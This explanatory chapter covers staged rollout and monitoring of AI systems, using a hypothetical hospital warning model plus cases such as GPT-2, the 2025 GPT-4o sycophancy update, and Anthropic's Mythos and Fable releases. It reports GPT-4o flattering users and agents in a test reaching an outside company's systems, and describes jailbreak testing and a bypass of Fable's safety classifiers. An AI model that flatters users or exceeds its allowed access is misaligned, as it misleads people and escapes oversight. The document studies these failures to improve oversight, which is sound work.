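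No doctor saw the faulty predictions, so no child had an unnecessary operation because of them. A test on old records might have missed the fault, because old records may not pass through the same software as live ones. The hospital managers should therefore run the warning model silently even if they have already checked it on past patients. A silent month in all 20 hospitals would cover about 500 deteriorating patients, enough to tell a 50% catch rate from an 80% one with near certainty. Nobody would respond to the alarms, so they wouldn't change the outcomes they predict.

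If the model is good, patients go without its warnings during the month of silent running. Silent running also doesn't test how staff respond to the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. It also could not show whether nurses would answer the model's alarms promptly or start to ignore them after a week of false ones.

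Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established about the patients. There are no formal guidelines for these trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the trials should become mandatory.

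### Internal use

AI companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model can stay at this internal stage permanently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. One researcher called this a big risk because outsiders would have less information.

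In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test reached the systems of an outside company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. As the incident shows, testing can expose outsiders to a system before its release, so a company also needs limits during testing and someone with the power to stop a test.

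### One hospital for a month

Suppose the managers skip the silent month and replace the night rounds with the model in one typical hospital, where about 25 patients deteriorate each month. The model should catch about 20 of them if it works as tested, but only 12 or 13 if it catches half. The managers decide in advance to stop using it if it catches 15 or fewer.

If the model catches each patient with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it catches exactly k of the 25 is:

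P(k) = C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k)

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from 25. Adding up the results for every k from 0 to 15 gives the chance of stopping. It is 0.89 if p is 0.5 and 0.02 if p is 0.8. Other thresholds would give a different balance between the two errors:

| Stop if the model catches | Chance of stopping a model that catches 50% | Chance of stopping a model that catches 80% |
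|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| 15 or fewer | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 17 or fewer | 0.98 | 0.11 |

If the model catches only half, the hospital will miss about 7 more patients in the month than the managers expected. If all 20 hospitals had started together, they would have missed 150 more.

The failing model still has an 11% chance of passing, so the next stage needs a gate too. Suppose that stage lasts a month in four hospitals, with about 100 deteriorating patients, and the managers stop if the model catches 70 or fewer. A model that catches half has almost no chance of passing. Over both stages, the failing model would on average miss about 11 more patients than expected (7.5 + 0.11 × 30).

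The second gate also helps with milder failures. If 19 false alarms count as one miss, as before, a model that replaces the rounds must catch at least 70% of deteriorating patients to do no net harm. A model that catches 65% is worse than the rounds, but the first gate would stop it only 37% of the time, compared with about seven times in eight for the second.

Staging also delays the benefits of a good model. At the manager's estimate of a 30% chance of failure, starting with one hospital instead of all 20 does harm equivalent to about 5 missed patients in the first month, because the other 19 keep their less effective rounds. If the managers then use the first gate to decide whether to launch everywhere or return to the rounds, they avoid harm equivalent to about 26 missed patients in each later month, compared with launching everywhere at the start and never stopping.

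These figures depend on an accurate count, so reviewers have to check the records of every patient in the hospital, not only those with alarms. If a nurse answers an alarm in time and the patient stays well, the reviewers must not count that alarm as false, or they will make a good model look worse than it is.

### An experiment on society

Limiting a launch to one hospital does not by itself make it acceptable to the patients there. Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that introducing a technology before there is much experience operating it is in effect a social experiment, so it should meet conditions like those for experiments on people.

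He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that it is hard to change. For example, before the launch the managers could cancel the warning model with little disruption. Two years later they would know its catch rate well, but they might have dismissed the night staff and planned every shift around the alarms.

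Van de Poel supports trying to predict a technology's effects better, but he expects surprises to remain and warns that prediction can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. He therefore also recommends introducing a technology gradually and learning from what happens, an approach he traces to the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Gradual introduction escapes Collingridge's dilemma only if people can still reverse the change when they learn something. Until the model had passed the last gate, the hospital group would have to keep enough night staff to restore the rounds.

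Van de Poel derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics, together with a principle of responsibility:

- **Avoiding harm:** People should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should then monitor the experiment, be able and willing to stop it, contain the risks, increase its scale deliberately, keep it flexible, and avoid weakening society's ability to cope with surprises.
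- **Doing good:** It should be reasonable to expect social benefits, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy:** Those affected should receive information, be able to influence the experiment and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it.
- **Justice:** Vulnerable people should have extra protection or particular benefits, or be left out. Risks and benefits should be fairly shared, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

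The one-month trial at one hospital does well on small steps and reversibility. But it fails the first condition if the managers have not tested the model on old records or run it silently, which would have taught them much of the same at almost no risk to patients. The trial also does badly on justice unless the hospital keeps the rounds for older patients, whom the model misses most often.

Consent is the hardest condition to apply. In a drug trial, researchers normally ask each participant for consent. Van de Poel thinks this is often impossible for a new technology, because nobody can identify everyone it will affect, one refusal could block it, and the information people would need may not exist. He replaces individual consent with collective approval. Since a majority could then impose sacrifices on a few, he adds the rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it. A patient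 could withdraw by asking for ordinary rounds, but only if conscious.

Van de Poel allows stronger moral reasons to override these conditions, so they are not a checklist. This makes the framework flexible, but it also lets a company decide that its own reasons are strong enough. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where employees may find it difficult to refuse to take part.

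Some philosophers question the word "experiment". According to *Editors' Overview*, Kroes argues that control, as scientists understand it, loses its usual meaning in systems made up of people and technology. Hansson wants to distinguish experiments from non-experimental observations. This matters in practice because people may learn very little from a launch without a planned comparison. The managers could learn more by choosing the first hospitals at random and comparing them with those that keep the rounds.

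### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and propaganda, so it published four versions over nine months, increasing in size from 124 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in February to 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it worked with four research organisations. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the largest.

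In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plan, but it did not specify how much of either would be enough. By November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that caution worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody had noticed the misuse.

Other people could also bypass the stages by replicating the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but doubted that it deserved the fanfare.

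A staged release can also fail through a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. Once people have their own copies, the company cannot withdraw them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every release check.

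OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
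- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None specifically measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

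OpenAI had to decide whether to launch the update when its scores were good but testers were uneasy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

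A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users liked the update partly because it flattered them, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident of the wrong conclusion. The company had also used thumbs-up ratings to train and judge the model, which made the ratings a weak check before release because they were the same signal that caused the problem.

A longer stage might have helped. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of its weekly users for those four days, it would have reached about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. But OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem, since fewer people would have complained.

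In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. A defender of OpenAI could reply that experienced testers often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But the company could decide beforehand what to do when testers are uneasy, such as spending another week with a small group.

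OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some updates, and better notice to users. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected only subtle changes, so people did not know they were trying something new. That was a moral failure under van de Poel's conditions, as well as a communication error.

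### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic limited access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

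On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It also said that general release would require highly robust safeguards that the company had yet to develop. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The company had been working on them for months, so this may have been the end of a long process. But its announcements gave no numerical threshold that would let outsiders see what had changed in that week. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. An Anthropic executive told Nolan that the timing reflected confidence in the safeguards.

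The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, but said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

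Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. If each hour were an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as one success in about 330 hours, by the rule of three, and determined attackers can keep trying for far longer. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

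On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

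Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations.

The government had the power to stop the release, but it and Anthropic had not agreed on what should justify doing so. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and find. A shared scale would make such decisions more predictable but would not settle who should apply it, and a company that scores the faults in its own product has an interest in the result.

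### What can get past the gates

Early users often differ from later ones. Suppose the managers choose a first hospital where three quarters of the deteriorating patients are under 75, as in the developer's test. The model would catch 80% of the deteriorating patients there and have a 98% chance of passing, but it would catch only half across the group. Choosing the first hospital at random makes this less likely, and starting with hospitals that differ from the developer's is better still. Project Glasswing had a similar gap at first, since Anthropic says power, water and healthcare were not well represented among the original partners.

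Early access also gives the chosen users an advantage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that developers who choose the users themselves may be accused of favouritism, and that testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide instead. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Fixing flaws in widely used software protects people outside the project too. But some of the largest technology companies also got early use of a powerful general model, which may have helped them in ways unrelated to security.

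Competition can shorten the stages. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If they do, a long delay would protect people only until a rival released something similar. This is a good reason to use the delay to fix software, but a company can also use the same reasoning to justify skipping a gate. The argument is weaker for the hospital group, whose patients gain nothing if it is the first to install a warning model.

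Rare and slow harms are the hardest to catch. If the model seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a hospital with 500 patients has only a 5% chance of seeing a case in a month, while the whole group would see about one a month. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many harms emerge only after other organisations build a model into their products and use it widely.

Even a large trial can miss harms that develop slowly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Similarly, if nurses take six months to stop checking patients for whom no alarm has sounded, the model could pass a one-month trial in every hospital and the harm would begin only after the last gate.

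## Monitoring systems in use

Post-deployment monitoring measures a system's behaviour and effects once it is in real use. An organisation needs it to notice harms that begin only after the last gate. The same measurements show whether forecasts made before the release were right.

### Signals to watch

The managers of the 20 hospitals could watch five kinds of signal. The earliest ones are the least informative about harm.

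| Signal | Example | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages and pulse readings | At once | A change in what a reading means |
| Outputs | Number of alarms a day | At once | Alarms for the wrong patients |
| Complaints | Reports from nurses and families | After days or months | Failures that nobody notices |
| Outcomes | Which patients deteriorated | After hours or months, or never | Cases where the alarm changed the outcome |
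| Effects on groups | Catch rate for patients with a rare disorder | After months or years | Groups that nobody thought to define |

Counting outputs is enough to reveal some sudden changes. A daily count would have shown the jump in Epic's sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. But the warning model's failure lowers the number of alarms only slightly, and the count does not show that half the deteriorating patients trigger no alarm.

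Complaints depend on somebody recognising a failure. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model works across a population. A nurse who finds a missed patient can report it, but she cannot tell whether it is one of the 100 misses a month that the managers expected or one of the 150 additional misses.

### Outcomes that come late or never

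The true outcome is the best evidence, but it can take a long time to arrive. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 100 accepted customers have an average 5% chance of defaulting within 12 months. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the bank must wait until the year ends before it can compare the number of defaults with the expected five. During that year, the bank continues to lend using the same model.

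Hospitals learn outcomes sooner, but a useful alarm changes them. Suppose the warning model works as tested and 500 patients a month would deteriorate without treatment. The model raises alarms for 400 of them, and nurses who respond in time prevent some of these patients from deteriorating. The records then look like this:

| Share of the 400 that nurses save | Recorded deteriorations with an alarm | Recorded deteriorations without an alarm | Recorded catch rate |
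|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Half | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Three quarters | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The model's recorded performance falls as nurses respond better to its alarms, so a recorded catch rate of 50% could come from a good model and excellent nurses, or from a bad model whose alarms help nobody.

The two cases differ in the number of missed patients, which is 100 in the first and 250 in the second. These patients set off no alarm, so alarms could not have changed what happened to them. The managers would therefore do better to track the rate of deterioration among patients without alarms, which is 1.2% if the model works and 2.8% if it catches only half. This rate is imperfect too, because it would also rise if the hospitals began admitting sicker patients.

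Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study feedback loops using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment after five days for anyone they are worried about. If they book appointments for most high-risk patients and these prevent some returns, the model seems to have overestimated those patients' risk.

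One remedy is to decide at random who gets the appointment, then weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the care she received. If 90% of high-risk patients get an appointment, each patient who does not counts as ten, and together these patients are used to estimate what would have happened if no high-risk patient had got one. Randomising a follow-up visit may be acceptable, but a hospital could not ignore a tenth of its alarms about patients in danger. The alternative is to estimate the probabilities from how doctors usually decide. This works only if doctors sometimes go against the model, and Feng and colleagues note that they are less likely to do so when the model is accurate.

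In 12 simulated settings, a monitoring chart that did not correct for treatment was the fastest to detect a fault that affected all patients, but it could be among the slowest when the fault affected only some. Among the methods that did correct for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the model was overconfident about any group of patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports a related simulation in which a simple chart of the error rate gave many extra false alarms after clinicians changed how much they trusted the model, even though the model itself had not changed.

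Another way to get outcomes sooner is to have a language model extract them from medical notes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that reads diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff then inspect the disagreements. This saves a lot of work, but the language model's mistakes will cause some of the disagreements, so someone has to monitor the extracted diagnoses too.

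### The population stability index

While they wait for outcomes, banks check whether their customers still resemble the people on whose records they built the model. They usually do this with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides a measurement such as age into bands and compares the share of people in each band then and now:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the share in band j when the developer built the model, P_j is the share now, and the sum runs over all the bands. The index is 0 if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one.

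Suppose three quarters of all patients in the developer's hospitals were under 75, compared with a quarter in the new group. For these two bands, the index is:

(0.25 − 0.75) × ln(0.25 / 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.25) × ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

This is more than four times the upper cut-off, and the managers could have calculated it from admission records before anyone deteriorated. But they would have needed the developer's age figures. If they had compared each month with their own first month, the index would have stayed close to 0, because the mismatch was there from the start.

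The PSI would be much less useful if the cause were beta blockers, which slow the pulse. Suppose 20% of the developer's patients had a low pulse, 50% a medium one and 30% a high one, and the shares in the new group were 25%, 50% and 25%. The PSI would be only 0.02, even though a medium pulse may now signal danger in many patients.

The index can also signal a change when customers' risk has stayed the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody has become less likely to repay. The index cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in how they are measured, so an analyst has to investigate.

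The cut-offs are rough too. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Neither version accounts for the number of cases. With ten bands and only 100 patients, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about one time in three. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two populations, as would happen if a hospital began admitting children.

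Standard significance tests have the opposite weakness: with enough cases, they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the change is statistically significant (p = 0.0015). They suggest also measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to interpret. The overlap is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding these up. It is 50% in the age example and 95% in the pulse example.

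### Charting a drifting error rate

Once outcomes arrive, the managers can look for a rise in errors. Checking each month separately will reveal a large jump but can miss a small, lasting increase. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the formula for an upward shift:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ₀ − k)

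For the warning model, x_i is the number of patients missed in month i, and μ₀ is the expected number, 100. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in S_i and is commonly set to half a standard deviation, about 4.5 here. The chart signals when S_i passes a threshold h, often four standard deviations, or about 36.

Suppose the model worked as tested at first and then became slightly worse:

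| Month | Patients missed | Missed minus 104.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 111 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 109 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 114 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 112 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 6 | 117 | 12.5 | 40.5 |

The chart signals in month 6, even though every monthly figure is within the normal range of 82 to 118. A manager who looked at one month at a time would have seen nothing wrong. The group's actual failure is much easier to detect, because with 250 missed patients the total reaches 145.5 in the first month.

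As with the PSI, the target μ₀ has to come from the developer's test. If the managers set it to the average of their own first three months, they would treat 250 misses as normal.

A lower threshold gives faster warnings but more false ones. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes setting the threshold so that a hospital performing to target gets a false signal about once every five years. With a separate chart for each of the 20 hospitals, the managers would have to investigate about four false signals a year. That is manageable, but it would not be if they also had a chart for every ward and every kind of patient.

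### How long a small group must wait

Suppose patients with a rare blood disorder make up 2% of the group's patients and deteriorate as often as everyone else. About 10 of them deteriorate each month across all 20 hospitals. The one-hospital trial used 25 deteriorating patients to tell a failing model from a good one. The group takes a day and a half to collect 25 cases from all its patients, but two and a half months to collect 25 from patients with the disorder. A single hospital would see one such case every two months and would need more than four years to collect that many.

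Smaller faults take longer still to detect. The managers would need about 155 cases to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the fault. Collecting that many cases would take nine days for all patients, but over 15 months for those with the disorder.

A chart of all patients would be slow to reveal a failure limited to those with the disorder. If the model stopped catching anyone with the disorder, it would miss 10 of them a month instead of two. Total misses would rise only from 100 to 108, and the chart above would take around ten months to signal. A separate count for the disorder would show 10 misses out of 10 in the first month, a result with about a one in 10 million chance of occurring if the model were working as tested.

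The managers therefore need separate counts for some groups, but each count adds another chance of a false alarm. If they check 50 groups with a 2% chance of a false alarm in each, they should expect about one false alarm per round. Feng and colleagues also point out that such checks work well only if the chosen groups match the group affected. For example, a count by age would not isolate a fault that affects only people on a certain drug.

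Sharing records would shorten the wait. If 200 similar hospitals using the same model pooled their results, they would collect 25 cases of the disorder in about a week. But somebody has to organise this, and hospitals and developers may have reasons not to share records of their failures.

### NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on why monitoring is difficult, numbered AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops from the spring of 2025, with over 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and on 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds. The hospital examples here are invented:

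| Kind | Question | Example in the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The number of missed patients |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Whether readings and alarms arrive |
| Human factors | How well do people and the system interact? | Whether nurses still answer alarms |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Whether outsiders can alter readings |
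| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the hospitals keep required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it have wide effects on people's lives? | Whether patients get better care overall |

The first problem is a lack of trusted standards. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The right measures also depend on the use, so a tool that suits a bank may not suit a hospital ward. Other participants wanted to know where to find tools that had already been assessed. Several papers make the same complaint, though one suggests that researchers may be overlooking useful methods from outside AI.

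Companies have weak incentives to monitor their AI systems. Monitoring costs money, requires experts who are hard to hire, and may uncover problems that a company would prefer not to publish. Participants said that customers have little reason to pay for it as an extra feature. Companies that compete to release products quickly may see monitoring as a delay, and reporting an incident can expose them to legal claims.

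Participants were also unsure what should happen after an alert. One found no clear plan for dealing with an anomaly, and others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who had the authority to act. This is a serious gap because even an accurate chart doesn't help if nobody responds to it. The hospital group could name one person to receive each alert, give her a deadline, and decide in advance what she checks, perhaps starting with the data feed, then patients' ages, then a sample of records.

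Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. If so, that is unfortunate for hospitals, which cannot tell from a model's logs whether nurses have stopped making their usual checks.

The NIST report collects experts' views, so it is good evidence of what they find difficult but not of how common each problem is. It focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, though much of the report applies equally to a small warning model.

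### Models that grade live traffic

Chatbot companies usually can't find out whether a user followed the chatbot's advice or what happened next, and they have far too many conversations for people to read. They can instead have another language model grade the conversations using written instructions. OpenAI did this when it compared its forecasts of how GPT-5 models would behave with their behaviour after release.

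A grader's flags are hard to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them. A grader catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, or 999, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. If the number of dangerous conversations doubled to 200, total flags would rise from 1,079 to 1,158. But if that number stayed at 100 and a change in the subjects users discussed raised the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.1%, total flags would rise even more, to about 1,179.

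People can check the flagged conversations to remove false alarms, but finding what the grader missed is harder. The 20 dangerous conversations it passed are spread among almost 99,000 others, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of the passed conversations at random would probably find none. A grader can also miss a whole type of fault if its instructions don't mention it, or if it makes the same mistake as the chatbot. For example, if both models treat an unsafe dose as safe, the grader will approve the chatbot's advice to take it.

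Graders also cannot see people's intentions. The developers of Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying how people use its models, acknowledge that it cannot definitively determine why someone made a request (cited in Rao and colleagues). A question about poisons, for example, might come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person. The developers add that patterns in one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

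Privacy limits what companies can examine and share. People discuss their health and relationships with chatbots, and reading those conversations to protect users also intrudes on them. Companies can limit what they publish to aggregated results, but Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary showing that thousands of people asked about medicines would protect their privacy, but it could hide the fact that three of them received a recommendation for a lethal dose. Removing names is not always enough, since times and details of activity may identify a person. One study of chatbot conversations also found that automatic detectors missed much of the sensitive information.

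Companies may also have promised business customers not to share their data, and the law may forbid sharing personal records without consent. Some AI use leaves no central record. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see the conversations or the mistakes. Employers have a similar problem if their staff use chatbots through personal accounts.

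### How much monitoring hospitals do

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2024 national survey of American hospitals, 71% of which used predictive AI built into their patient-record system. Of these, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% did not know whether they did.

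Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but also included hospitals whose models were not built into the record system. In their sample, 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their predictive models. Of these, 40% already used generative AI, compared with 39% of the others, so experience of monitoring does not seem to have been a condition for adopting it.

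These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Only about half of those invited took part, and they reported on themselves. A "yes" could mean anything from a weekly chart of missed patients to a single review a month after the launch. About three quarters of hospitals held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it also makes it easier for each to assume that another is monitoring the system.

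The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons Nong and her team suggested for why some hospitals don't test: cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires testing. The team found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. Patients at small independent hospitals may therefore have less protection, although those hospitals are also less likely to use AI.

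Manufacturers seem to plan for monitoring less often than hospitals report doing it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and recommends statistical tests that need few labelled outcomes.

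### Whether monitoring catches harm sooner

The FDA's main tool for tracking devices on the market is a database of adverse event reports, which manufacturers must file when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices with AI functions, more than 98% of which concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices may be unusually faulty or very widely used, or their makers may be more careful about reporting. Nobody can tell which, because the database does not record how often people use each device.

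The reports are often incomplete or misleading. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two were classified as deaths, but according to the reports themselves, the device was not responsible for either. *From model failure to system harm* cites another set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm. Such reports prove that harm happens, but its frequency cannot be calculated from them.

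Some failures do not fit the reporting system. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. No individual result is clearly wrong, since some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy, so the error appears only when someone looks at the whole group. The same problem would arise with the warning model, because its developer never promised that it would catch everyone. A hospital could treat each of the 250 missed patients as an expected error and never file a report.

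Recalls offer a more direct test of whether reports give early warning. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found 43 recalls, half of them within 458 days of approval. They searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports of problems, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

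Recalls affected 27% of devices with reports and 2.7% of those without. Reports may have prompted some recalls, but a serious fault could also cause both. The count includes every report up to August 2024, so some reports may have followed a recall instead of leading to it. The recalls without reports may reflect good private monitoring, if manufacturers found those faults before anyone outside did.

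None of these studies compares patients whose hospitals monitored a model closely with patients whose hospitals did not, so the case for monitoring rests more on calculations than on measured benefits. In the hospital group, a monthly chart of missed patients would signal a fault after the model had missed 150 more people than expected. If the fault went unnoticed for 458 days, the model would miss about 2,260 more than expected.

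## Stopping, reversing and answering for harm

How much harm a fault does before someone stops it depends on a few quantities that an organisation can estimate before the launch.

### Harm before containment

A simple formula combines these quantities:

harm = harm rate × people exposed × (time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse)

The harm rate is the extra harm per person, and the number of people exposed is counted per day or month. The warning model misses 150 more patients a month than the managers expected, out of 10,000 admissions, so the harm rate is 1.5%. That is about five extra missed patients a day. The total then depends on how well the group has prepared:

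| Preparation | Detect | Decide | Reverse | Extra missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart, one named decision-maker, night staff kept on | 30 days | 1 day | 2 days | 165 |
| Monthly chart, but a committee decides and the night staff have left | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 600 |
| No chart, the same committee, no night staff | 360 days | 30 days | 60 days | 2,250 |

In the second case, 75 fewer patients would be missed if the fault were detected twice as fast, and 290 fewer if the night rounds could be restored in two days. The group would therefore gain more from keeping its night staff than from a better chart.

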